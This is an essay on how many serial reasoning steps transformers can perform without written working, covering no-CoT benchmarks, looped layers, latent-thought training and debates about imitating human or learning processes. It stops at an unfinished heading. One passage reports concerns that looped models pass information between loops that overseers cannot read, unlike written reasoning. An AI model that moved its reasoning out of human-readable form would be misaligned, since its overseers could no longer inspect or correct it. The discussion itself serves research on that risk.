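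Written reasoning also gives a model more computation of every kind, and Kurtulush says the experiment can't separate this from the extra serial depth. On 164 programming problems, working through the task in words first raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score from 62.2 to 85.4 percent but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's from 74.4 to 45.7 percent. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The direct condition allowed 256 tokens here, enough to write a whole function, so it didn't test what the models could do in a single pass.

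### What newer models solve without working

The limits in Kurtulush's results are not limits of transformers in general. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, without written working, about half of the mathematics problems that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. The newest measurements are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compared it with the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks. Astra's instructions were to give the final answer as its very first token, and its count of hidden reasoning tokens was zero. These are some of the scores, in percent:

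| Task, without written working | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 100 |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Astra had a different prompt from GPT-5.5 and answered each question once instead of eight times. But most of the differences are far too large for that to matter. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, and it scored higher on school word problems without written reasoning than the best of Kurtulush's models did with written reasoning.

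The same analysis converts the scores into a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon without written working is about 3 minutes. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics. The range is partly guesswork because Astra got at least 98 percent on ten of the benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the real scores gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes only after the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This is a reasonable guess about very long tasks, but the estimate depends on the number of imaginary benchmarks and roughly doubles if they add three instead of ten.

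The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many serial steps it requires. A person may spend twenty minutes trying many approaches one after another, while a model can try some of them in parallel. Sudoku and KenKen, where each deduction tends to depend on the last, remained difficult for Astra.

Experiments with filler tokens, which have no useful content, show more directly that models are limited by more than depth. If the user's message ends with the numbers from 1 to 500, the model has 500 more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it can perform hardly any more steps in sequence. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler could replace written reasoning on certain artificial tasks, but reported that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with it on common benchmarks. Astra, however, scored 12 percentage points higher on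 competition mathematics with the count to 500. The count made no clear difference on several other tasks, and just ten filler tokens lowered Astra's score by 14 points on a set of numerical strategy questions.

When written reasoning helps a model with mathematics, some of the benefit may come from the extra parallel computation that more tokens allow, rather than from more sequential steps. One could test this by replacing the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens. Any difference in performance between the two would come from the sequential steps or from the content of the reasoning.

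OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design, so we can't tell exactly how much deeper it is than its predecessors. Among open models, even a much bigger one may not be much deeper. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model is only 2.6 times as deep as the 1-billion-parameter one, by the upper bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. OpenAI has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but the difference from more recent models could be larger. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

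### Repeating the layers

One way to make a model that much deeper is to loop some of its layers. A looped model usually has a few initial layers, a block of middle layers that it runs several times, and a few final layers. With s initial layers, r layers in the block, t final layers and k loops, the model is

s + r × k + t

layers deep. Four initial layers, a block of eight and four final layers have the weights of a 16-layer model. With ten loops, the model is 88 layers deep.

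Because the block has the same weights in every loop, it can't learn a separate table for each repetition, as the layers of an ordinary stack can. This makes it more likely to learn a reusable step rule, but doesn't guarantee it. The block might learn something that works for the number of loops used in training and fails when run for more.

The model also needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of loops, which makes the model a fixed-depth transformer again. The number can also depend on the length of the input, or the model can stop when another loop wouldn't change its prediction, as in the multiplication where no column had more than 9.

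In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal studied looped models where the number of loops is log₂ n, rounded up. A single such model can simulate any finite automaton on inputs of every length. The earlier construction by Liu, Ash and colleagues needed different weights for each length, so it showed only that a deep enough model exists for each length, not that one set of weights works for all of them. The looped model can also determine whether a route exists between two points in a network. Under standard conjectures, fixed-depth models can't solve this problem in general, and the same is true of the five cups.

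An ordinary model with a fixed number of layers can do the same up to some input size, as with the cups. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to find routes in networks of up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for up to about 2.1 billion points. Adding width instead of layers would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial in the input size.

Loops can do more than the same number of written steps, because a loop passes on the vectors at all positions, while a written step passes on one new token. Ten loops are enough to combine 1,000 swaps of five cups, since each loop can join pairs of rearrangements throughout the list. Ten written tokens are not enough in general, because a number of tokens logarithmic in the length of the list doesn't help with this problem. Logarithmic depth is probably not enough for Rule 110 and other P-complete problems.

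*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes a larger looped language model. It has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers, of which it repeats the middle four. With 32 loops, it is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose it later. More loops improved the model's answers, but the size of the improvement depended on the task. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation for a short description, the model was close to its best after about eight loops. School mathematics and programming continued to benefit from more. At its best, the model used as much computation per token as a standard one with about 50 billion parameters.

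The strongest model reported to use looped layers is Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the method for part of the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, objected to the alarm that followed and said the company had limited the looping to keep the model's written reasoning readable. Critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further, since nobody can read what passes from one loop to the next.

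Kahn's article doesn't give Astra's accuracy at different numbers of loops, so we can't tell how much of the improvement without written working comes from the loops. Better training could account for much of it. A modest increase in depth could also matter, because doubling the number of levels in a model that combines steps in pairs squares the length it can handle.

In most looped models, a token's vectors in loop 3 can use only what earlier tokens had computed by the same loop, so a longer text still adds almost no depth. Geiping and colleagues also proposed a version where the loops share their stored vectors, so a token can start from the finished results of the tokens before it. Sheffield and colleagues point out that depth in such a model grows in proportion to the length of the text, as in a recurrent network, even though each token gets the same number of loops.

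### Whose steps the model takes

A model with enough steps could go through a process as the generator did, or it could use the steps for something else. What it does with them depends mainly on how it learned to use them.

A model can learn the steps of a process most directly by copying worked solutions, if its training text includes them and not just the answers. Predicting the next token then means predicting the next line of the solution, so the model learns the steps used by whoever or whatever produced the text, but only those that were written down. Someone who multiplies 47 by 86 on paper may write 282, 3,760 and 4,042 but do the carries in their head. A model trained on this text learns to write the same intermediate numbers, but has to find its own way to get from one number to the next. If the gaps are small enough for a single forward pass, the model can multiply longer numbers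 by writing more lines.

Training on written steps can greatly affect what a model learns. In a 2021 study that Kurtulush cites, Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters on school word problems. It solved 20.6 percent of them after training on full solutions and 5.2 percent after training on final answers alone.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that end in a right answer more likely. Training doesn't reward the model for following the generator's method. The model might learn to always multiply by rounding first, as in 47 × 86 = 50 × 86 − 3 × 86 = 4,300 − 258, if that is easier. These steps are the model's own, although they usually start from habits it copied from text. This is fine for anyone who only wants the product, and the model may even find a better method than the one in its training data.

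Training a model to get right answers is a drawback if the aim is to learn what the generator does. Suppose the generator is a pupil who never carries when multiplying. From column totals of 32, 80 and 42, the pupil writes 3,202. A model trained to copy the pupil's working should make the same mistake with new numbers. A model trained to get right answers will write 4,042, so it multiplies better than the first model but predicts the pupil less accurately.

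The remaining way is to train the model to do the written steps inside its layers. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained a model on problems with full written working. They then removed the working a little at a time, starting from the beginning, and continued training after each cut until only the question and answer remained. With this method, GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy and no written steps. Ordinary training on questions and answers failed for numbers longer than four digits.

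Both versions of GPT-2 Small had 12 layers, so the ordinary one had enough depth for the task. Its training didn't find weights that solved it, while training with written working did. The same training problem may explain why the 16-layer models couldn't apply a cellular automaton's rule four times in one pass.

It is unclear whether the absorbed steps are still the generator's. They begin that way, but once the written steps are removed, the model is trained only on the answer, and its layers can rearrange the work in any way that still produces that answer. They might compute the partial products in the original order or all at once, and the accuracy figures don't show which. To find out, researchers would have to look for the intermediate results inside the model and change them, as they did with Othello boards.

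The same question is more pressing for looped layers, because no text shows what a vector should contain after, say, the third loop. Unless researchers add intermediate targets, a looped model has to develop its own steps during training, even when it learns from worked solutions.

Absorbing steps is also limited by the model's depth, unlike writing them out. Sheffield and colleagues count a model with absorbed steps as no deeper than before, because it has the same layers and only what they compute has changed. This limit may never matter for multiplication, because a shallow parallel method exists for numbers of any length. For a process without such a method, a model can absorb only as many steps as its layers can carry out, and has to write out the rest or repeat its layers.

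## Hashes, factorisations and proofs: text that hides the work behind it

Unlike a worked solution, most text leaves out the steps that produced its results, so a model can't copy them. Sometimes the result comes first, and the model has to predict a cause from its effect. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used two such cases to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. One is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by its primes. The other is a hash, a short scrambled code computed from a text, followed by that text.

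### Writing a line and predicting it

A program writes each line of the first list by picking two primes, say 89 and 97, multiplying them and printing "8633 = 89 × 97". A model that has read "8633 =" then has to give 89 a high probability. It could divide 8,633 by each prime in turn until one leaves no remainder, which happens at the 24th prime. It could also use a shortcut, because 8,633 is 93² − 4² and its factors are therefore 93 − 4 and 93 + 4. But this shortcut is quick only if the two primes are close together.

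With primes of 300 digits, the program needs about 90,000 single-digit products, while there are about 10²⁹⁷ primes of that length to try. Better methods than trial division exist, but the work in the well-known ones grows far faster with the number of digits than the work in multiplication. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.

The line would be much easier to predict if the primes were printed first. The model's loss would be about 987 bits on each prime, because it couldn't predict which ones the program had picked, but it could then multiply them to get the product. With the product first, a perfect predictor would have about the same total loss, all of it on the product. A model that can't factor would have roughly 987 bits more, because it can't work out the first prime from the product. Once the first prime is printed, it can find the second by division. These extra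 bits are time-bounded entropy in the sense of Finzi and colleagues, which means they are unpredictable only to a predictor with limited computation.

Unlike the steps of Rule 110, trial divisions don't depend on one another, so a wide enough model could do them all at once in a few layers. The total amount of work is the obstacle that makes the task impossible. Hashes combine both obstacles. The common hash function SHA-256 scrambles each block of text in 64 rounds, each using the result of the one before, so even going from text to hash takes many serial steps. Going from hash to text also requires searching through possible texts.

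A model that only has to produce convincing lines of its own can avoid the search. If it can write privately before it answers, it can pick two primes, multiply them and then print the line with the product first. It would have learned the generator's process completely but still couldn't predict the next line of someone else's list.

Yudkowsky thinks ordinary text contains many milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports the day's events, which perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People revise some texts for hours or days, while GPT-4 had to predict each word in about 200 serial steps, by his estimate. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. He concludes that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do. He was arguing against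 the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The factoring list shows that predicting text can require more ability than writing it, but not what a model will learn from the task.

### A hard task and an imperfect predictor

In a reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees an encrypted copy of the opponent's move before choosing. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games is not impressive, because random play does as well. Christiano thought that predicting text as well as GPT-4 did was probably much easier than matching humans at what humans do.

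The same applies to the list of primes. A model can lower its error by learning how long the factors are and how to get the second from the first, and then stop improving. A half-finished search hardly improves the guess, so small changes to the weights that move the model towards a full search do little to reduce its error.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, added that both people and GPTs have limited resources, which they have to use where they reduce prediction error most. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but we learn almost nothing from that about how they think. In his view, a model would usually waste its effort trying to predict someone's random slips, but the simplest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to imitate the process that causes them. For example, learning to multiply without carrying, as the pupil does, takes much less capacity than memorising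 a table of the pupil's wrong answers. So limited resources can favour learning the process, provided that it is short enough for the model to run.

Kulveit also rejected the contrast with humans, since brains too spend part of their effort predicting their next sensory input. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar comparison, drawing on the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding. If brains organise themselves by predicting their input, training on prediction doesn't by itself determine how a system thinks.

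Christiano also asked a question closer to what "learning the process" means, which is whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would write, or by predicting what a person would write. He suggested comparing the model's direct prediction of how a news story turns out with the forecast it reaches by predicting the written reasoning of a person working out the outcome. If the second forecast is better, the model has copied steps that work for the same reason they work for people. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because a model also learns a lot about news stories that no person knows.

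The pseudonymous writer janus had proposed a related view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. A model of physics can start from one state of the world and repeatedly compute the next. In the same way, GPT can start from a text and continue it token by token, and the text may contain a character who plans, argues or lies, and whose goals needn't be GPT's. Earlier thinkers, Astral Codex Ten explains, had expected an advanced AI to be an agent with its own goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions, but janus thought GPT was none of these.

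This suits a conversation, where each line mostly responds to earlier ones, but it fits the list of primes poorly. No process that runs forward from 8,633 leads to 89, so the model has to work backwards to what the program did before it printed anything. Yudkowsky doesn't mention simulators in his title, but in his last line he rejects them along with imitators.

Tom Shlomi, another commenter, pointed out that a lot of text gives outcomes before causes. If a chess record names the winner before it lists the moves, a good enough predictor should play better after reading that White won. Shlomi thought this could produce superhuman play. But a win for White is also evidence that Black blundered, and a model trained on human games will predict the blunder too. A commenter called titotal objected that dedicated chess programs are far stronger than GPT for the same amount of computation, because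 their training rewards good moves rather than the moves humans would make. As an extreme case, Shlomi described a text that gives the outputs of logic circuits before the inputs. Predicting it perfectly would solve a huge class of search problems, including factoring. He didn't expect any GPT to do this, and he attributed that to architecture and training rather than to the goal of prediction.

### What a finished proof leaves out

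Mathematical proofs also put results before the work that led to them. To prove that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3, a textbook may begin with "Given any ε > 0, let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7." The writer found the 7 by working backwards from x² − 9 = (x − 3)(x + 3), where x + 3 stays below 7 as long as x is within 1 of 3. A reader or a model has to accept the 7 or guess the calculation behind it.

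That calculation is short and easy to recover from the rest of the proof, but the false starts may leave no trace. A mathematician may spend two weeks on an induction that fails, notice why it fails, and publish a three-page proof that depends on those two weeks but never mentions induction. Two people could even publish the same proof word for word, one after a month of failures and the other after a lucky hour, and nobody could tell from the proof alone which was which.

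Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised this objection in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Abram Demski. Demski thought that AI far beyond human ability would more likely than not arrive by 2030, and Benson-Tilsen wanted to know why. One possible answer was that a model can learn the core methods of thought from human text. Benson-Tilsen replied that the "discovery process isn't trained", because the text shows a series of leaps. He said that Pólya, Hadamard and Gromov wrote about how they think, but that nearly all other mathematicians leave out the process of discovery or tidy it up afterwards. Even a mathematician who wanted to record everything couldn't, because many ideas disappear before the mathematician notices them.

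Demski accepted much of this. He agreed that a bigger GPT wouldn't start predicting authors by simulating their brains. He thought the real disagreement might be over whether the important parts of thinking are well enough represented in the training data and in the models that labs could soon build. He expected that they were, or that more of the same kind of progress would supply what was missing. His example was a model trained to prove theorems. At first it would improve its tactics in written reasoning. To improve further, it would have to invent new abstractions for the problem in front of it.

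Demski's example doesn't really answer the claim about text. As with multiplication, a model rewarded for right answers may find its own process, including false starts, without learning the one people use. Benson-Tilsen's objection is still strong against the narrower claim that a model learns how people find proofs by predicting finished ones.

### Inferring the thoughts behind a text

Several research groups have tried to put the missing work back into the training text. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a document as the compressed result of a longer train of thought, much of which a reader can reconstruct. Their method has three parts:

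1. They cut each document into passages of about eight sentences on average.
2. They gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini a passage and the three before it, and asked it to write the background knowledge and reasoning behind the passage.
3. They trained a smaller model on the passages and these "latent thoughts" together, putting each thought before its passage or after it at random.

With ordinary next-token prediction, the small model learns to reason and then write if the thought comes before the text, and to infer the reasoning from the text if the thought comes after it.

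The small model was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and the documents were 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. GPT-4o-mini added about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts. All the models in the comparison trained on up to 8 billion tokens, counting repetitions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
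| 8 billion tokens of new text | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added by GPT-4o-mini | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |

Some of the gain surely comes from copying a stronger model. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, so copying can't explain the difference between the last two rows. When the researchers kept the thoughts but no longer paired them with their passages, the scores fell to 22.4 and 20.2 percent, so the pairing seems to matter, especially on GSM8K.

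Ruan and colleagues then let the small model write most of the thoughts itself. After a first round of training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for a separate set of documents, it proposed four thoughts for every new passage. The researchers gave each a weight,

w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X),

where X is the passage and Z the thought. The top is the probability that the model writes this thought and then this passage. The bottom is the probability that it proposes the thought after it has seen the passage. They picked one of the four at random in proportion to the weights, trained a new model on the result and repeated the cycle.

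The weights favour thoughts that the model could plausibly have had before it saw the passage. In an invented example, the model would write thought A with probability 0.02 before seeing the passage, and the passage would then follow with probability 0.5. The product is 0.01. If the model proposes A with probability 0.1 after reading the passage, A's weight is 0.01 divided by 0.1, or 0.1. Thought B reveals the passage's conclusion, so the passage follows it with probability 0.9. But the model would write B beforehand with probability only 0.001, and it proposes B in hindsight with probability 0.3, which gives B a weight of 0.003. Between these two thoughts, the procedure picks A about 97 percent of the time.

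Scores on MATH rose for three cycles, and the model's predictions of new documents improved for four. Proposing more thoughts per passage also helped, up to eight, the most the researchers tried. GSM8K scores fell from cycle to cycle when the model was prompted with a few examples, but not after further training on that type of problem.

Others have applied the idea to more text. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) adds model-written thoughts to scientific and legal documents and compares training on these with training on the original documents. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports gains with up to 100 billion training tokens, with the largest gains on tasks that need reasoning.

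None of this recovers the two weeks of failed induction. Ruan and colleagues call the generated thoughts a stand-in for real human ones and describe them as typically clean and consistent, which is nearly the opposite of what Benson-Tilsen says is missing. The prompt showed GPT-4o-mini where the passage was going and told it to supply background and derivations, so it was unlikely to write down an approach that fails. Ruan and colleagues also call the thoughts "myopic", because each one explains a few sentences, while someone writing a paper or a novel plans on several levels at once.

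### Thinking before the next token

Another way to fill the gap is to have the model write its own thoughts during pretraining and reward the ones that help it predict the text. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, gave a model the beginning of a text and had it write eight separate trains of thought, each ending in a guess about what comes next. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the text exactly and 0 otherwise. Training then made the successful trains of thought more likely. The model can therefore use thousands of sampled tokens to make one prediction, instead of a single forward pass.

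The text was 4,428 competition problems in mathematics with their solutions. The researchers skipped tokens that a small model found easy, such as the second half of a common phrase. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason in writing, and tested it on three overlapping sets of tokens of increasing difficulty. These are the percentages that it predicted correctly:

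| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct prediction | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Before training, thinking first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| After training, thinking first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

The middle row is surprising because the model could reason about mathematics, but reasoning about the next token nearly always gave the wrong answer until the model was trained to do it. After that training, reasoning scored three or four points higher than direct prediction, but it required a long chain of thought for every token.

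In one published example of the thoughts it learned to write, the model is predicting what follows "we can go over some" in a lesson on the length of vectors. The thoughts list words that commonly follow this phrase ("examples", "steps" and "methods"), describe how educational texts are usually organised, and note that the document has headings. These are sensible ways to guess the next word, but whoever wrote the lesson presumably knew what was coming and never wondered which word was most common. The trained model also used phrases that mark a guess, such as "probably", far more often than a similar model did when solving problems.

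Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far).

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that isn't given the thought. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A thought that makes the right token less likely gets a negative reward. The method can score every token of ordinary text this way, so it doesn't need an answer key or a selection of hard tokens, although the researchers scored one random token per document. They also criticised Dong and colleagues for starting from a model that could already reason, which makes it hard to tell whether the method would help one that couldn't.

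They started with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. Its average over a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0 percent, compared with 30.9 percent after ordinary training on the same tokens. After both versions received the same further training in reasoning, they averaged 42.5 and 39.9 percent, so about half of the advantage remained. A 12-billion-parameter model improved much more, from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but unevenly. Its science average rose by 23 points, while its score on one set of competition problems dropped from 70.6 to 57.2 percent. Further training reduced the lead in science to about 6 points. Much of the initial gain would probably have come from later training anyway.

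*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of reasoning inside models, still describes rewards during pretraining as a new line of work. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) uses such rewards to move training further from imitation. The model has to write the whole next passage, and a teacher model judges the result. A good original passage can serve as the standard, but if the original is badly written, unsafe or false, the model should write something better. The model therefore learns what the author might have done at their best instead of what they actually did.

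### Whose thoughts are they?

The reward that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use, averaged over the tokens that could come next, is exactly the amount by which a thought improves the model's predictions. It doesn't measure whether the text's author had a similar thought. The weights in Ruan and colleagues' method come a little closer to measuring this, because they also depend on how likely the thought was beforehand. But the model itself estimates that likelihood, and it learned to do so from GPT-4o-mini and its own earlier guesses.

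Researchers often test whether a model uses its thoughts by deleting them, blanking them out or replacing them with thoughts from another question, then checking whether the answers get worse. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) applies these tests to models whose thoughts are vectors instead of text. Previous studies had found that removing the thoughts from two earlier designs, Coconut and CODI, changed accuracy very little, so the models were hardly using them. The paper's own model does get worse without its thoughts. But a model could also depend on thoughts that no author ever had, so these tests can't show whether its thoughts match an author's.

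Evidence about how a text was written has to come from outside the finished text. Suppose ten mathematicians each prove the same lemma and log all their attempts, including the failures. A model that has never seen the logs reads the ten finished proofs and tries to reconstruct the thinking behind each. Judges who don't know which proof a reconstruction came from then match it to one of the ten logs. They should see only the parts of the logs that left nothing in the final proof, because otherwise they could match a reconstruction to a log by the steps both share with the proof. If the model has only learned how people generally prove such lemmas, the judges will be right about one time in ten. If they do much better, the proofs contain traces of how each person worked and the model can detect them.

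An easier test is to try the reconstruction on new problems. If it captures how someone works, it should help predict what that person does next, including mistakes. From the pupil's answer of 3,202 for 47 × 86, a model might infer that the pupil never carries, and use that to predict the pupil's answer to 38 × 57. A reconstruction that only makes 3,202 look likely may not predict any other answer. The test works well for habits that show in the results. But if a mathematician tried an induction that failed and left no trace in the proof, even a perfect predictor of finished proofs could only guess at it from what mathematicians usually try, and it could learn that only from the few who wrote down what they tried.

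## A learning agent imitated by a model whose weights are frozen

A record of a program learning to play a video game can include every failed attempt, in order, with the score that followed, whereas a finished proof leaves its failed attempts out. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that a transformer trained on such records could not learn to learn the way the program does. One reply attributed this limit to the transformer's fixed depth rather than to imitation. A series of experiments that began in 2022 seems at first sight to prove Byrnes wrong.

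In Byrnes's thought experiment, a deep Q-network, a type of program that learned Atari games in 2013, plays Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The network starts with random weights and improves over a million steps. A transformer watches and learns to predict each move from the ones before it. Its weights then stay frozen while it plays on by itself, always making the move it expects the network to make. Byrnes thinks the transformer can copy how the network plays at a given moment, just as a language model can imitate a person as they are today. But he doesn't think it would keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it played far better than the network ever had. He would say the same even if the transformer's input could hold all 10 million moves.

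### What the Q-network changes as it plays

Q-learning estimates a number Q(s, a) for every situation s and possible move a, namely the total future reward to expect after making that move. After each move, the program corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the moves a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate is 4, the move breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the best estimate in the new situation is 5. With γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate goes up from 4 to 4.15. In a deep Q-network, a neural network computes the estimates from the picture on the screen, and each correction changes its weights slightly.

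The corrections build on one another. In a corridor of 50 squares with a reward at the far end and all estimates starting at zero, the first walk corrects only the estimate for the last square, because every other square leads to one whose estimate is still zero. The second walk also corrects the estimate for the square before it, and the first square's estimate is not corrected until the fiftieth walk. Yet anyone who reads the record of the first walk can see where the reward is. Q-learning needs the other 49 walks only because it passes the correction back one square per walk.

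### Every program, or one stack of layers

Byrnes would have said that an ideal imitator could learn the process itself. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs that predict well then gain weight at the expense of the others. One of these programs is the Q-network with its update rule. Suppose this program takes 100,000 bits to write down, including its random seed, and a simpler rival gives the network's actual moves half as much probability on average. The rival's weight relative to the true program's then halves with each move, on average, so the true program overtakes it after at most about 100,000 moves. The predictor is then running the real learning algorithm and will improve as the network would. Nobody can build such a predictor,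 because it would have to run infinitely many programs, including some that never finish.

Training a transformer searches only among forward passes through the same stack of layers. According to Byrnes, it ends with whichever pass comes closest to the Q-network's behaviour. Gradient descent stops when the weights freeze. From then on, Q-learning would have to run inside the vectors that the transformer computes as it reads, with its own network and its own way of changing that network's weights. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of a large learning algorithm lead is to run them with code that changes actual weights, which makes the imitator unnecessary.

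A commenter asked whether a single forward pass with 1,000 to 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4.5, a large model from 2025, might be enough to simulate Q-learning. Byrnes replied that the commenter had left out the millions of steps, each of which can depend on the ones before it. He also says that replacing the single pass with 10,000 passes of written reasoning would make no difference.

Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean acquiring new ways of understanding things, as distinct from keeping track of new information. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing the context. Byrnes doesn't conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. His post takes no position on how much today's models owe to imitation, or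 on whether a system that keeps retraining its own weights would work. In the comments, he goes further than the post's title and says he believes that reinforcement learning can't teach a frozen model to learn in this way either. He also believes that a model can't work fluently with interconnected new concepts that appear only in its input, such as those in a textbook on an unfamiliar field of mathematics.

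### How many steps fit into D layers

A commenter called davmre thought the obstacle was the transformer's fixed depth, not imitation, as Byrnes had argued. Imitation could work in principle, davmre wrote, but a transformer with D layers can carry out at most on the order of D steps of gradient descent in one pass, however long its input is. This limit would apply whether the model was trained by imitation, reinforcement learning or any other method. A model with the right kind of recurrent state would escape it. Davmre thought such a model might even learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm's update rule from enough examples, since the algorithm applies the same rule over and over.

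The 2013 network had roughly 680,000 weights. A transformer with 100 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes 409,600 numbers for every token, so the vectors of two tokens have room for all the weights. The difficulty is updating them a million times, one after another.

But a student might not need to do them one after another. Take a model with a single weight w, whose best value is w*, and an error of ½(w − w*)². The slope of the error is w − w*, so a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 gives

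w_new = w − 0.01 (w − w*),

which removes 1 percent of the distance to w*. After 1,000 steps, the fraction left is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If w started 5 away from its best value, it is now 0.0002 away. Gradient descent gets there through 1,000 updates in a row, while the formula takes nine squarings and five other multiplications.

The shortcut still works when a linear model has many weights and sees a different training example at every step. Each update still has the form w_new = Aw + b, where the matrix A and the vector b depend only on the example. Two such updates combine into a single update of the same form, whatever w is, so a thousand of them can be combined in ten rounds, just as a thousand cup swaps can.

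Q-learning updates are harder to combine, because each one contains a maximum, and which move is best depends on the current estimates. In a deep network, the slope for each weight also depends on all the other weights, and no one knows a general way to summarise two updates that is simpler than doing one after the other. No one knows a formula for the weights after a million updates either, though one may exist. But the student needs only the moves that the network would make, not its weights, and as in the corridor example, the moves can be much easier to work out. So davmre's bound holds for a model that runs gradient descent step by step, but it hasn't been proved for a model that reaches the result some other way.

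A student that keeps playing on its own also gains serial depth with every move, as a language model does with every token it samples. But Breakout has only four actions, so each move carries at most two bits back to the student's first layer, whereas the Q-network starts each update from weights that hold the full result of the previous update.

### One layer as one step of learning

Transformers can carry out a little gradient descent within a forward pass. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how one attention sublayer can do one step on examples in the input. Suppose the input contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the task is to predict y when x = 3. A linear model predicts y as wx, starting with w = 0. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 raises w to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction is 3.

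Attention can produce the same number without storing w. It multiplies the new x by each of the old ones, which gives 3 and 6. It then weights the two values of y by these products, adds the results and scales the sum by 0.1, which gives 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3. A second layer can do the same with the remaining errors on the two examples, which are 1 and 2, and add 1.5 to the prediction. The right answer is 6, and each further layer halves the remaining error.

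Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers with a simplified form of attention on many random problems of this type. The one-layer models made almost exactly the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. The models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, because they had also learned to transform the inputs so that each step removed more of the error. Their method was better than the one davmre's count assumes, but it still had few steps.

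Byrnes himself cites this result as evidence that a frozen model can imitate a small number of weight updates. It is weak evidence about large numbers of updates, because the problems were linear and a parallel method exists for linear problems.

### Algorithm distillation

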